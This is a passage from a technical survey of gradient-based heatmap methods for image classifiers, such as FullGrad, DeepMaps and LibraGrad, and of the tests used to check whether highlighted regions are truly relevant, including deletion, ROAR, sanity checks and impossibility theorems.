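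They conclude that the biases contribute very little to VGG-16's class scores. That is too strong for this image, where the biases supply 8 of the 23.7 points, about a third. Nearly half of those 8 points come from fully connected layers that FullGrad leaves out. The claim holds better for the network's decisions, because a bias that raises all class scores by a similar amount doesn't change which score is highest.

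In the survey mentioned earlier, VGG-16 was one of the classifiers that kept almost all of their accuracy without biases. But Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) had found in *Bias Also Matters* that biases contribute noticeably to correct predictions, so their importance varies between networks.

### DeepMaps

Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues proposed that FullGrad works because it combines information from many layers. Deeper units depend on larger patches of the image, so their maps can show structures that single pixels can't. To act on this idea, they built a method without biases, DeepMaps:

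1. At each layer, multiply every activation by the target's gradient, and add up the channels at each position.
2. Take absolute values, rescale the result to between 0 and 1, and enlarge it.
3. Add up the maps of all layers.

Since DeepMaps rescales once per layer and not once per channel, every layer has the same weight, however many channels it has.

They compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 100 classes, by replacing pixels with the average colour of the training images. With VGG-16, the predicted class changed after they replaced about 20 percent of the pixels at random. When they replaced the highest-scoring pixels first, it changed after about 10 percent with DeepMaps, and after roughly 12 to 14 percent with FullGrad, Grad-CAM, plain gradients and gradient times input. When they replaced the lowest-scoring pixels first, the prediction with DeepMaps stayed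 the same until they had replaced 60 percent of the image on average. DeepMaps also had the smallest change in class score when they replaced up to 10 percent of the pixels in this order, and the largest when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels first.

A map that always highlights the middle of the picture could do well on such tests, because photographers tend to centre their subject. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues therefore repeated the removal using the maps of five other randomly chosen images. With DeepMaps, removal based on an image's own map took almost 20 percentage points fewer pixels than removal based on the other images' maps. The difference was about 10 points for plain gradients and zero for random maps. In pairwise comparisons, DeepMaps came first on seven of eight measures.

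They distrust the eighth measure, partly because it favours gradient times input for the wrong reason. Grey counts as zero in their set-up, so gradient times input gives grey pixels the lowest scores. Removed pixels are also turned grey. Integrated gradients has the same problem with black pixels on MNIST.

They also combined each method with SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input. All the maps looked smoother, but smoothing improved the score only for plain gradients, and DeepMaps without smoothing still scored best.

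### What the comparison says about biases and layers

DeepMaps uses activations instead of biases and also rescales per layer, so its better results alone cannot show which change from FullGrad helped. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues give some indication with a test on VGG-16. They made a heatmap from each layer alone and measured how specific it was to the image. In every layer, activations gave a better map than biases when the channels were added before rescaling, and in the last convolutional layer the bias map was no better than a random one.

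Rescaling each channel separately, as FullGrad does, improved the bias maps, especially in that last layer. The formula above suggests that this is because rescaling cancels the size of each channel's bias and leaves only the gradients, whereas adding the channels first lets a few large biases dominate.

Within a layer, it made little difference whether activations were added before or after rescaling. This suggests that DeepMaps' advantage comes mainly from the activations. A single-layer test can't establish this, however, because rescaling per channel also gives more weight to layers with many channels when the layers are added together. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues leave open whether using only some of the layers would work better than using all of them.

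FullGrad came first in Srinivas and Fleuret's ImageNet test, which used a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues used the original version without it, where biases matter far less. FullGrad's defenders can therefore reasonably argue that the gazelle figures are weak evidence about Srinivas and Fleuret's network, whose implicit biases may have been large.

The reply is strong as regards the class score, but weaker for the heatmap, because rescaling per channel cancels large biases as well as small ones. Results for ResNet-50, which has batch normalisation, also limit it. DeepMaps, FullGrad and Grad-CAM came out about equal there, and which was best depended on the measure:

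- FullGrad allowed the most low-scoring pixels to be removed before the prediction changed, but its lead over Grad-CAM was not statistically significant.
- DeepMaps was the most specific to the image when low-scoring pixels went first, beating Grad-CAM on 52.7 percent of images.
- Grad-CAM was the most specific when high-scoring pixels went first, beating DeepMaps on 51.1 percent of images.

DeepMaps achieved this with the activations of 17 layers and no biases, while FullGrad used the batch normalisation parameters of 53 layers. FullGrad's maps also had a chequered pattern, which was much fainter in DeepMaps. So FullGrad catches up with DeepMaps in a network where biases matter, but including the biases gives it no clear advantage even there.

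### When adding layers makes a map worse

Combining layers does not help every method. In *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023), Dong, Jiang and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps at the five stages of VGG-16, turned them into object outlines, and measured how well these overlapped with the true outlines. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the last stage alone scored 25.3 out of 100. Adding the two stages before it lowered the score to 22.8, and using all five lowered it to 21.6. Each of the first four stages scored only 10 to 14 on its own.

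Layer-CAM, by contrast, rose from 26.1 with one stage to 30.8 with five. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position if that gradient is positive, whereas Grad-CAM uses one average gradient for the whole channel. An average may work badly in early layers, where the same edge detector can support the class at one position and count against it at another. FullGrad scored 28.2 on the photographs, above ordinary Grad-CAM. On pictures of industrial surface defects, it scored 22.1, below Grad-CAM's 25.7.

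Dong and colleagues made the added layers useful to Grad-CAM by discarding negative and small positive gradients, which raised its five-stage score on the photographs to 28.3. Early layers thus contain usable detail mixed with noise, and a method benefits from them only if it can suppress the noise. These scores measure how well the heatmaps match the outlines of objects, which may differ from the pixels the network used.

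### FullGrad+ in vision transformers

FullGrad+ combines the two ideas by counting both biases and activations. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the sum of gradient times activation over all layers, starting with the input, plus every bias-gradient once. In the small network, gradient times input sums to 6, gradient times activation at the hidden layer sums to 3.5, and the bias-gradients add −1.5, so the total is 8. Applying the full-gradient formula once from the pixels and once from the hidden layer would give 4.5 + 4.5 = 9, which counts u's own bias twice. Neither total equals u's value, because both count contributions to it at more than one layer.

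FullGrad+ also deliberately omits the rescaling, so layers with larger values count for more. *SkipPLUS* argues that equal weights suit convolutional networks but not vision transformers, whose early layers gave noisy maps. When the researchers dropped the early layers one by one, two starting points stood out, the first layer and the middle one. The variant that starts in the middle leaves out the first half of the network.

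### Correcting the gradients

Transformers pose a more basic problem for all these methods, because they contain operations for which the full-gradient formula fails. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) shows that the formula gives twice the true value for a product of two parts that each satisfy it, as with x1·x2 in the previous section, and zero for a quotient of two such parts. For example, at x1 = 6 and x2 = 2, x1/x2 is 3, but the gradients are 0.5 and −1.5, so multiplying them by the inputs and adding the results gives 3 − 3 = 0.

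Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a group of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations leaves the result unchanged, so gradient times activation must sum to almost zero over the group, however large the output is. Srinivas and Fleuret would assign the rest of the output to implicit biases.

LibraGrad instead changes the backward pass and leaves the network's output alone:

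- In layer normalisation, it treats the standard deviation as a constant. In the example, x1 then gets 3 and x2 gets 0.
- In attention layers, which average information from different patches of the image, it treats the weights of the average as constants.
- In activation functions that multiply a number by a gate, it treats the gate as a constant.
- Where two branches of the network multiply each other, it halves the gradient of each.

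With these changes, the average gap between FullGrad's total and the model's output fell from 11.0 to 0.0 across seven vision transformers. The table shows two other averages over the same models. The deletion score measures how much removing the highest-scoring patches first lowers accuracy, and the segmentation score measures how well the heatmap matches the outlines of objects. Higher is better for both.

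| Method | Deletion | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.4 | 38.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.1 | 43.3 |
| Gradient times input | 30.7 | 39.9 |
| Gradient times input, corrected | 45.1 | 54.8 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 43.4 |
| FullGrad+, corrected | 64.2 | 67.9 |

The best uncorrected method designed for transformers had a deletion score of 49.8. The researchers also switched off the corrections one at a time in one model, EVA2-S. Removing the layer normalisation correction lowered the deletion score from 71.7 to 49.9, close to the 48.0 of ordinary FullGrad+. Removing the attention correction lowered it to 65.2.

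Results from the same model most clearly separate the effect of the biases from the effect of combining layers. Corrected gradient times input, which uses neither hidden layers' activations nor biases, scored 64.1. Corrected FullGrad+ without biases scored 71.5, so combining layers added 7.4 points. Including the biases added another 0.2, bringing the score to 71.7. This is good evidence for the explanation that Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues proposed, although it comes from a different kind of network and a method without FullGrad's rescaling.

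The corrected gradient is no longer a true gradient, so it doesn't predict the effect of a small change to the image. Because the correction treats the attention weights as constants, the map also assigns no relevance to a patch that affects a unit only by directing attention to another patch.

### Units in early layers

If FullGrad works by combining layers, it should help less with units that have few layers beneath them. A class score in VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers beneath it, while a unit in the third convolutional layer has only two. The maps from those two layers are at or near the full resolution of the image, so they can't provide the coarse detail that fills in whole objects.

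The extreme case is a unit at one position in the first layer, where only the unit's own bias contributes, and only at that position. On the image (2, 1, 1), the pixel terms for h1 are (2, 1, 0), which rescale to (1, 0.5, 0). FullGrad adds a single spot with a value of 1 at h1's position, whatever the size of the bias. The heatmap is the absolute value of gradient times input with a bright spot in the middle, and the spot doesn't show which pixels matter.

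Early units may also need FullGrad less. Few paths connect them to the pixels and their receptive fields are small, so their plain gradients should be less noisy. Units near the top of the network are more like class scores, so the argument for combining layers is more likely to apply to them.

One could check this for units at increasing depths by removing pixels in the order of their FullGrad or gradient times input scores, measuring each unit's activation, and comparing the two methods. Srinivas and Fleuret, Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues, Dong and colleagues, *SkipPLUS* and *LibraGrad* report no such test, as they all evaluate heatmaps for the outputs of whole networks.

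## How can one test whether a highlighted region is truly relevant?

Different methods often give very different heatmaps for the same target. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, compared many methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation between the maps was 0.48 for a ResNet-50 classifier and 0.22 for a newer network, ConvNeXt-tiny. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. But some maps may be wrong, and researchers can't check them directly because nobody knows which pixels the network really used. They therefore test heatmaps indirectly, mostly by changing the image or the network and seeing how the target or the map changes.

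### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, usually by setting them to zero, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is right, the probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve indicates a better map. The insertion test starts from a black or blurred image and adds the original pixels in the same order, so a large area indicates a better map. A variant of deletion removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should change the probability as little as possible. If removed pixels turn black and insertion starts from a black image, this variant produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order.

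In the small network, u is 4.5 on the image (2, 1, 1) and 0.5 on a black image. The table compares two of the earlier heatmaps with the effects of changing a single pixel.

| Pixel | Fall in u if blanked | Change in u if added to black | IG from black | FullGrad, absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | +2 | 8/3 | 5.33 |
| x2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1/3 | 2.58 |
| x3 | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | 1.58 |

Blanking one pixel at a time ranks x2 above x3, as FullGrad does, while adding one pixel at a time reverses that order, as integrated gradients do. Both rankings are correct, because x2 raises u if h1 is already on and lowers it if h1 is off, as in the earlier comparison of paths.

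The full tests remove or add pixels cumulatively, and this reverses the result:

| Order of pixels | u during deletion | u during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 (FullGrad) | 4.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 |
| x1, x3, x2 (IG) | 4.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 3, 4.5 |

The order from integrated gradients now scores better on deletion, and FullGrad's scores better on insertion. Both orders begin with x1, so deletion compares x2 and x3 on an image without x1, while insertion compares them on an image that contains it. A deletion score therefore depends mostly on how pixels behave once the most important ones are gone. Nieradzik and colleagues show a similar conflict in practice, on an image for which one variant of integrated gradients ranks first under deletion and another ranks first under insertion.

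A ranking of single pixels cannot show that some pixels matter only together. On the image (1, 1, 1), h1 is 1. Adding x1 or x2 alone to a black image leaves h1 at 0, but adding both restores it to 1. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, therefore search for the best set of regions of a given size, which can differ from the set built by adding the best region at each step. In one of their examples, starting the ranking with such a set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

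Some search methods try out masked images and keep the regions that give the best target value. They therefore optimise nearly the same quantity that insertion and deletion tests measure, so their high scores on these tests are weak evidence that they explain the network better than a gradient method does.

### Artefacts from blanked pixels

The target can also change because blanked images look unlike anything in the training data. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 percent. The images therefore still held most of the information needed for classification, and much of the fall must have come from their unfamiliar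 look.

The problem affects some heatmaps more than others because the damage depends on the pattern of removed pixels. Scattered black pixels create many more artificial edges than a compact black patch. Blanking can even produce the pattern that a unit detects. In the small network, h2 is a simple edge detector that responds when x2 is brighter than x3. Blanking x3 on the image (2, 1, 1) creates an edge and raises h2 from 0.5 to 1.5. Filling x3 with the value of its neighbour x2 would leave h2 at 0.5.

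One remedy is to blur the selected pixels instead of blanking them. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, report that this reduces the artefacts on ImageNet. But a blurred region keeps its colour and rough shape, so blurring grass would barely change the response of a unit that responds to green areas. Another remedy, from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), is to fill in each missing pixel with a linear estimate plus some noise. A network trained to tell filled-in pixels from original ones did much worse with this method than when the pixels were filled with a fixed colour.

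Oliva and Lago-Fernández also combine two kinds of deletion in one score. They remove the k percent of pixels with the lowest scores, and separately the remaining pixels, which have the highest scores:

EPC = (k/100) · (performance without the lowest − performance without the highest) / original performance

Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls from 80 percent to 72 percent when the lower-ranked half of the pixels is blanked, and to 16 percent when the higher-ranked half is blanked. The score is then 0.5 · (72 − 16)/80 = 0.35. Both versions of the image have lost half their pixels, so the difference cancels out any damage that blanking does regardless of position, but not damage that depends on the pattern of blanked pixels.

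Nieradzik and colleagues change every pixel by the same small amount instead of blanking pixels. They choose the direction that most reduces the class probability, a standard way to fool a classifier. They then undo the change in order of the pixels' scores and measure how fast the probability recovers. The images stay close to the originals throughout. In the researchers' comparison, this was the only test that passed all the checks with deliberately uninformative maps.

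However, this test measures sensitivity. In the small network, lowering every pixel by 0.1 reduces u from 4.5 to 4.1. Restoring x1 recovers 0.2, while restoring x2 or x3 recovers 0.1 each, in proportion to the gradient (2, 1, 1). For small enough changes, the plain saliency map therefore gives the best possible order. The test is suitable for finding which pixels the target is sensitive to, but it is biased against methods that measure contribution.

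### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose to retrain the network on the modified images, so that the blanked pixels are no longer unfamiliar. Their test, Remove And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 30 percent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the modified training images.
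4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. The lower it is, the better the heatmaps found the informative pixels.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 ways to compute heatmaps on three data sets, either removing or keeping the highest-scoring pixels at five different percentages. It compared each method with a random ranking of the pixels and with an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network. The test required 540 modified data sets and five networks trained on each, which is far too much computation for most users. Keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest hardly distinguished the methods.

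To justify retraining the model after removing features, Hooker and colleagues built an artificial task with 16 features, only four of which depend on the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 and started on the other four.

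The same example also supports the opposite conclusion. All 16 features contain a shared noise term, and the best linear model uses the 12 features that are useless on their own to subtract this noise from the other four, so removing the 12 harms the trained model. A model retrained without them cancels the noise using only the four informative features. Deletion without retraining therefore better showed what the original model relied on, while ROAR was better at locating information about the label in the data.

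Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heatmaps. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels may have been useless, or they may have been redundant because a network can use the same information from another part of the image. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of a data set.

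Retraining also introduces an artefact, because the network can learn from the shape of the removed area. If a heatmap covers a bird exactly, blanking that area leaves a grey silhouette that the retrained network can recognise as a bird, so an excellent map could get a poor score. The noisy filling-in described above reduces this leak. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* drops retraining because the results with and without it agreed well enough when this filling-in was used.

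Smoother maps may also score better on ROAR. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so when the removed pixels are scattered, the network can infer what was removed from those that remain. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps improved its ROAR result to the level of the best two methods.

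### Object boxes and masks

The pointing game counts how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the labelled object. Other tests measure how much of the heatmap overlaps a hand-drawn outline of the object. Both take little compute, need no artificial images and are easy to understand.

Tests such as the pointing game compare a heatmap with an object mask, but the network may have relied on something other than the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a correct heatmap will highlight the water and fail the test, while an incorrect one that highlights the boat will pass. Nieradzik and colleagues object that these tests score a map by what the network *should* use. The same objection applies to human judgements. Oliva and Lago-Fernández support their score by showing that it agrees with regions that people marked on ImageNet photographs, but this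 is evidence of faithfulness only if the network uses the same regions as people do.

A high overlap is more informative if other evidence shows that the network relies on the object, for example if its prediction stays the same when the background changes. Even then, the network may use only part of the object, such as a dog's ears. A map that highlights only the ears would do well in the pointing game but score poorly on overlap with the dog's outline.

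### Randomising the network

A heatmap that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the top down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. They also randomised individual layers separately. In a second test, they trained one network on the correct labels and another on randomly shuffled labels, then compared the two networks' heatmaps.

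Randomizing the network's layers substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its product with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized, which agrees with the reconstruction result of Nie and colleagues.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the map values. With signs, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized. The maps stayed similar because both methods multiply by the input. For the pixels (0, 0, 1, 1), the unrelated gradients (3, −1, 2, −2) and (−2, 1, −1, 3) give the maps (0, 0, 2, −2) and (0, 0, −1, 3). The signs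 are reversed, but both maps highlight the same two pixels.

A relevance map can show edges even if the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter whose outputs are summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are on. That pattern is constant in a uniform area and changes at edges, so even a random filter produces a map that resembles an edge drawing.

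The test is easy to pass, since even a pattern of random dots computed from the weights would pass it. Some of the change in a map after the weights are randomised may also have causes other than the loss of what the network learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights makes the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to its gradients, and notes that the result depends on how one draws the random weights.

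Researchers disagree about whether failing the test disqualifies a method. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the images used distort the result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a trained and a random network may both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct. They designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits, and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. The maps from guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from those of a random network.

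This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training, but not that its maps are specific to the target. Yona and Greenfeld present a few examples to be judged by eye, and in each the network had learned to ignore the other object. If the network's lower layers had stopped responding to that object, a map that only reconstructed what those layers pass on would also omit it. Their results are therefore consistent with the finding that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for different classes.

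*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the version of the randomization check that starts at the top layer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies the check to a vision transformer and finds the maps more similar under ordinary correlation than under rank correlation, so a method's result still depends on the similarity measure.

### Images with a known irrelevant region

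One can also arrange the images or the network so that some region cannot be relevant. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, compare three such settings, all with four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid. They chose photographs that the network classifies with a confidence of at least 99 percent. The target is the score for the class of one photograph, and the test measures what share of the positive attribution falls on it:

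localisation score = positive attribution in the right cell / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

In the first setting, an earlier test called the Grid Pointing Game, the network processes the grid as one large image. If the grid contains two dogs of different breeds, features of the second dog may raise the score for the first dog's breed. A map that highlights both dogs would then be correct but would lose points.

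Rao and colleagues remove this possibility in the second setting, DiFull, by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own classification output. Nothing outside a cell can affect that cell's output. They also place photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of the class even when the output doesn't depend on it. The third setting, DiPart, separates only the outputs, so a cell's output can still depend on parts of the neighbouring photographs near its border, as in normal use.

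DiFull establishes with certainty which regions are irrelevant, but not which are relevant. A map that highlights the sky above a dog gets a perfect score as long as it stays within the dog's cell. Any method that passes numbers back only along the network's connections, such as the plain gradient or integrated gradients, cannot highlight anything outside the cell, so it gets a perfect score automatically. The grid in the first setting is a harder test, but its results are less certain.

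Rao and colleagues also warn against comparing methods at different depths. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network above the last convolutional layer, which is much easier than tracing a score back to the pixels. They therefore apply every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, and compare results only within each layer.

### The impossibility theorems

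Satisfying axioms doesn't guarantee that the regions a method highlights are relevant. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a method can be complete and linear and still reveal nothing about how the target responds to changes near the image. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the target from its baseline value. It is linear if, when the target is a sum of separate functions of single pixels, each pixel gets the score its own function would give it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

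Two functions of one pixel show the main idea:

- f(x) = ReLU(x − 1)
- g(x) = 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the image x = 2. A complete method must attribute the whole change to the only pixel, so the pixel's score is 1 for both functions. Yet brightening the pixel slightly raises f and lowers g. By linearity, the argument extends to images with many pixels, since one can choose a target that depends on this pixel alone.

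The theorem is about a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls". It covers every possible decision rule. Take the probability of a correct answer in the worst case of each behaviour, and add the two probabilities. The sum is at most 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. There are two assumptions:

- The baseline has some weight outside the range of changes in question. A black baseline meets this condition for any pixel that is clearly brighter than black.
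- The possible networks include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Large ReLU networks can represent such functions.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient does not depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always identifies whether the target is sensitive to a small enough change in a pixel. The theorem does not apply to FullGrad's heatmap either, because the heatmap is not complete, but this does not show whether the heatmap is reliable.

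The theorem concerns the worst case, and nobody trains a network to mislead its users. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also give an average result for the functions a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is a random number. With suitable baselines, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of these functions. They also trained networks on eight data sets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effect hardly better than chance. On the three image data sets, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did no better. Since a single pixel barely affects most classifiers, these experiments are weak evidence about whole regions, although the theorem extends to groups of pixels.

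Like Srinivas and Fleuret's counterexample, the theorem does not show that integrated gradients fails to explain the change from the baseline. The theorem also does not apply to some simple targets, such as an active unit in the first layer. Its second assumption fails there, because a single ReLU of a weighted sum cannot be made to behave in any way we choose. The gradient along the path is either zero or equal to the unit's weights, so dividing each score by the change in the pixel gives the weights up to a common factor.

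Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the network on many altered images. Suppose the target can never change faster than the pixel does, and the question is whether changing the pixel by up to 5 percent can move the target by more than 1 percent. With n random trials, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92 percent for five trials. Ten pixels that may change together require about 20,000 trials, so the method works for a small region but not for a whole image.

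*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Testing the heatmap of a hidden unit

Deletion and insertion are the easiest tests to adapt to a hidden unit, because one can simply measure the unit's activation instead of the class probability. Activations have no upper limit and vary in size between units, so one should divide them by the activation on the original image before averaging. Once the ReLU's input drops below zero, its output stays at zero however much further the input falls, so the sum before the ReLU is then the better measure.

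A random order over the whole image is also too easy to beat. Pixels outside the unit's theoretical receptive field have no effect on the unit, so any map that merely covers the field will do better. For a fair comparison, the random order should include only pixels within the field.

When testing a channel, one has to choose between measuring its activation at a fixed position and measuring its maximum over all positions. The channel in the two-position example has activations of 2 and 1 on the image (2, 1, 1). Blanking x1 lowers the left activation from 2 to 0, but the channel's maximum only falls from 2 to 1 because the right activation is still 1. Measuring at a fixed position tests what activated the unit there, while the maximum also depends on what else in the image could activate the channel.

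Retraining has no direct counterpart for hidden units. There is no reason to expect a newly trained network to develop the same unit in channel 52, and there is no accuracy to measure. One could train a second network to predict the original unit's activation from the modified images, but this would only show whether the images still contain the necessary information, not whether the original unit used it.

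Object masks fail as a test of relevance for hidden units because no label specifies what a unit should respond to. Bau and colleagues assigned concepts to units by comparing enlarged activation maps with outlines of objects and parts. Scoring heatmaps against the same outlines would be circular, because it would favour whichever method comes closest to an enlarged activation map.

For a hidden unit, the randomisation check only needs to cover the layers up to and including the unit's own, because later layers do not affect its activation. The top-down version therefore starts with the unit's own weights. Random weights may switch the unit off and leave a blank map, which looks like a pass, so the sum before the ReLU is again the safer target. The shuffled-label test cannot be used, because a unit in the original network has no counterpart in the network trained on shuffled labels.

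DiFull tests whether a method assigns scores to pixels that cannot affect the target. This needs no special construction when the target is a unit at one position, because the area outside its theoretical receptive field is already known to be irrelevant. The test catches methods that enlarge coarse maps, but it does not test the scores inside the field. For those, one could build a grid from one image patch that activates a channel strongly and three that leave it inactive, with the channel's sum as the target. One would have to check the channel again on the finished grid, because the borders between the patches are new edges that may activate it.

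## Which methods find the relevant regions for a class score?

Researchers have mostly applied these tests to class scores, and the resulting rankings of methods disagree. FullGrad beat Grad-CAM in the 2019 paper that introduced it, but in a later comparison it trailed Grad-CAM on one network and roughly matched it on another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in network, layer, map resolution and measure.

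### FullGrad's tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-100

Srinivas and Fleuret compared FullGrad with plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and a random ranking of the pixels. Their first test used ImageNet photographs and a VGG-16 network with batch normalisation. As in their MNIST test, they turned the lowest-scoring pixels black and measured the relative change in the output, this time for the class with the highest confidence. The change was smallest when they used FullGrad to score the pixels.

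Srinivas and Fleuret first tried the more common test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels. Several methods changed the output about as much as random removal did. Srinivas and Fleuret attribute this to the many scattered black dots that random removal creates, which disrupt the network's output. A map can score well on this test just by damaging the picture. Removing the lowest-scoring pixels first makes such damage count against a map.

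They claim only that this partly separates relevance from artefacts. The lowest scores in a noisy gradient map are scattered over the whole picture, including the object, whereas those in a smooth map form compact patches, often near the edge of the picture. Smooth maps such as those from FullGrad and Grad-CAM therefore have an advantage that may be unrelated to relevance.

The curves on Srinivas and Fleuret's poster cover roughly 0.1 to 10 percent of the pixels, or about 50 to 5,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The test therefore shows that FullGrad is good at finding the least relevant tenth of a picture, but not how well it ranks the other 90 percent.

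The second test, ROAR, removes the pixels that a method ranks highest. Srinivas and Fleuret removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels from CIFAR-100 images and measured the accuracy of a nine-layer VGG network. For SmoothGrad, they used a variant that squares the gradients before averaging them, because it had previously been among the best on this test. Averaged over three runs, removing the pixels chosen by FullGrad reduced accuracy most. This is better evidence that FullGrad finds important pixels, although ROAR may also favour smooth maps, and FullGrad's post-processing suited both tests.

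### Thirteen methods on 752 photographs

*Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) compares 13 existing methods on 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) reprints the same table of results, so the two papers count as one experiment. Both also propose a rival method, sharing ratio decomposition (SRD), which treats all channels at one position as a single vector and divides it into shares from positions in the layer below.

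The table shows four of their five measures, with VGG16 before the slash and ResNet50 after it:

- The pointing game uses the objects' outlines here, widened by 15 pixels, instead of boxes.
- The share in the mask is the part of all positive attribution that falls on the object.
- Fidelity sets 200 random pixels to zero, and correlates the sum of their scores with the fall in the class score.
- Stability measures how much the map changes when one adds a little noise to the image. Lower is better.

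| Method | Pointing game | Share in mask | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.793 / 0.654 | 0.394 / 0.370 | 0.093 / 0.063 | 0.181 / 0.172 |
| Gradient times input | 0.781 / 0.639 | 0.387 / 0.361 | about 0 | 0.181 / 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.869 / 0.759 | 0.416 / 0.382 | about 0 | 0.175 / 0.171 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.845 / 0.888 | 0.363 / 0.396 | about 0 | 0.190 / 0.166 |
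| Guided backpropagation | 0.892 / 0.871 | 0.480 / 0.498 | 0.022 / 0.022 | 0.100 / 0.112 |
| FullGrad | 0.796 / 0.938 | 0.362 / 0.387 | 0.107 / 0.123 | 0.203 / 0.689 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 / 0.946 | 0.431 / 0.424 | 0.175 / 0.128 | 0.583 / 0.757 |
| SRD at 28 × 28 | 0.948 / 0.952 | 0.566 / 0.579 | 0.206 / 0.142 | 0.406 / 0.375 |

Some of the differences are too small to matter. With 752 images, a pointing-game score near 0.8 has a margin of error of about 0.03. FullGrad leads saliency by two images on VGG16 and differs from Grad-CAM by six on ResNet50. Integrated gradients leads FullGrad by about 55 images on VGG16, which is unlikely to be chance.

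FullGrad's scores are close to those of saliency on VGG16, but most are close to those of Grad-CAM on ResNet50. This may be because FullGrad gives every channel the same weight and most of ResNet50's channels have coarse grids. Of the 26,560 convolutional channels in a standard ResNet50, about 40 percent have 7 × 7 grids, the same size as the Grad-CAM map in this comparison, and another 40 percent have 14 × 14 grids. FullGrad's map for ResNet50 is therefore largely a sum of coarse maps from deep layers. In VGG16, only 36 percent of the convolutional channels have 14 × 14 grids, and none have 7 × 7 grids.

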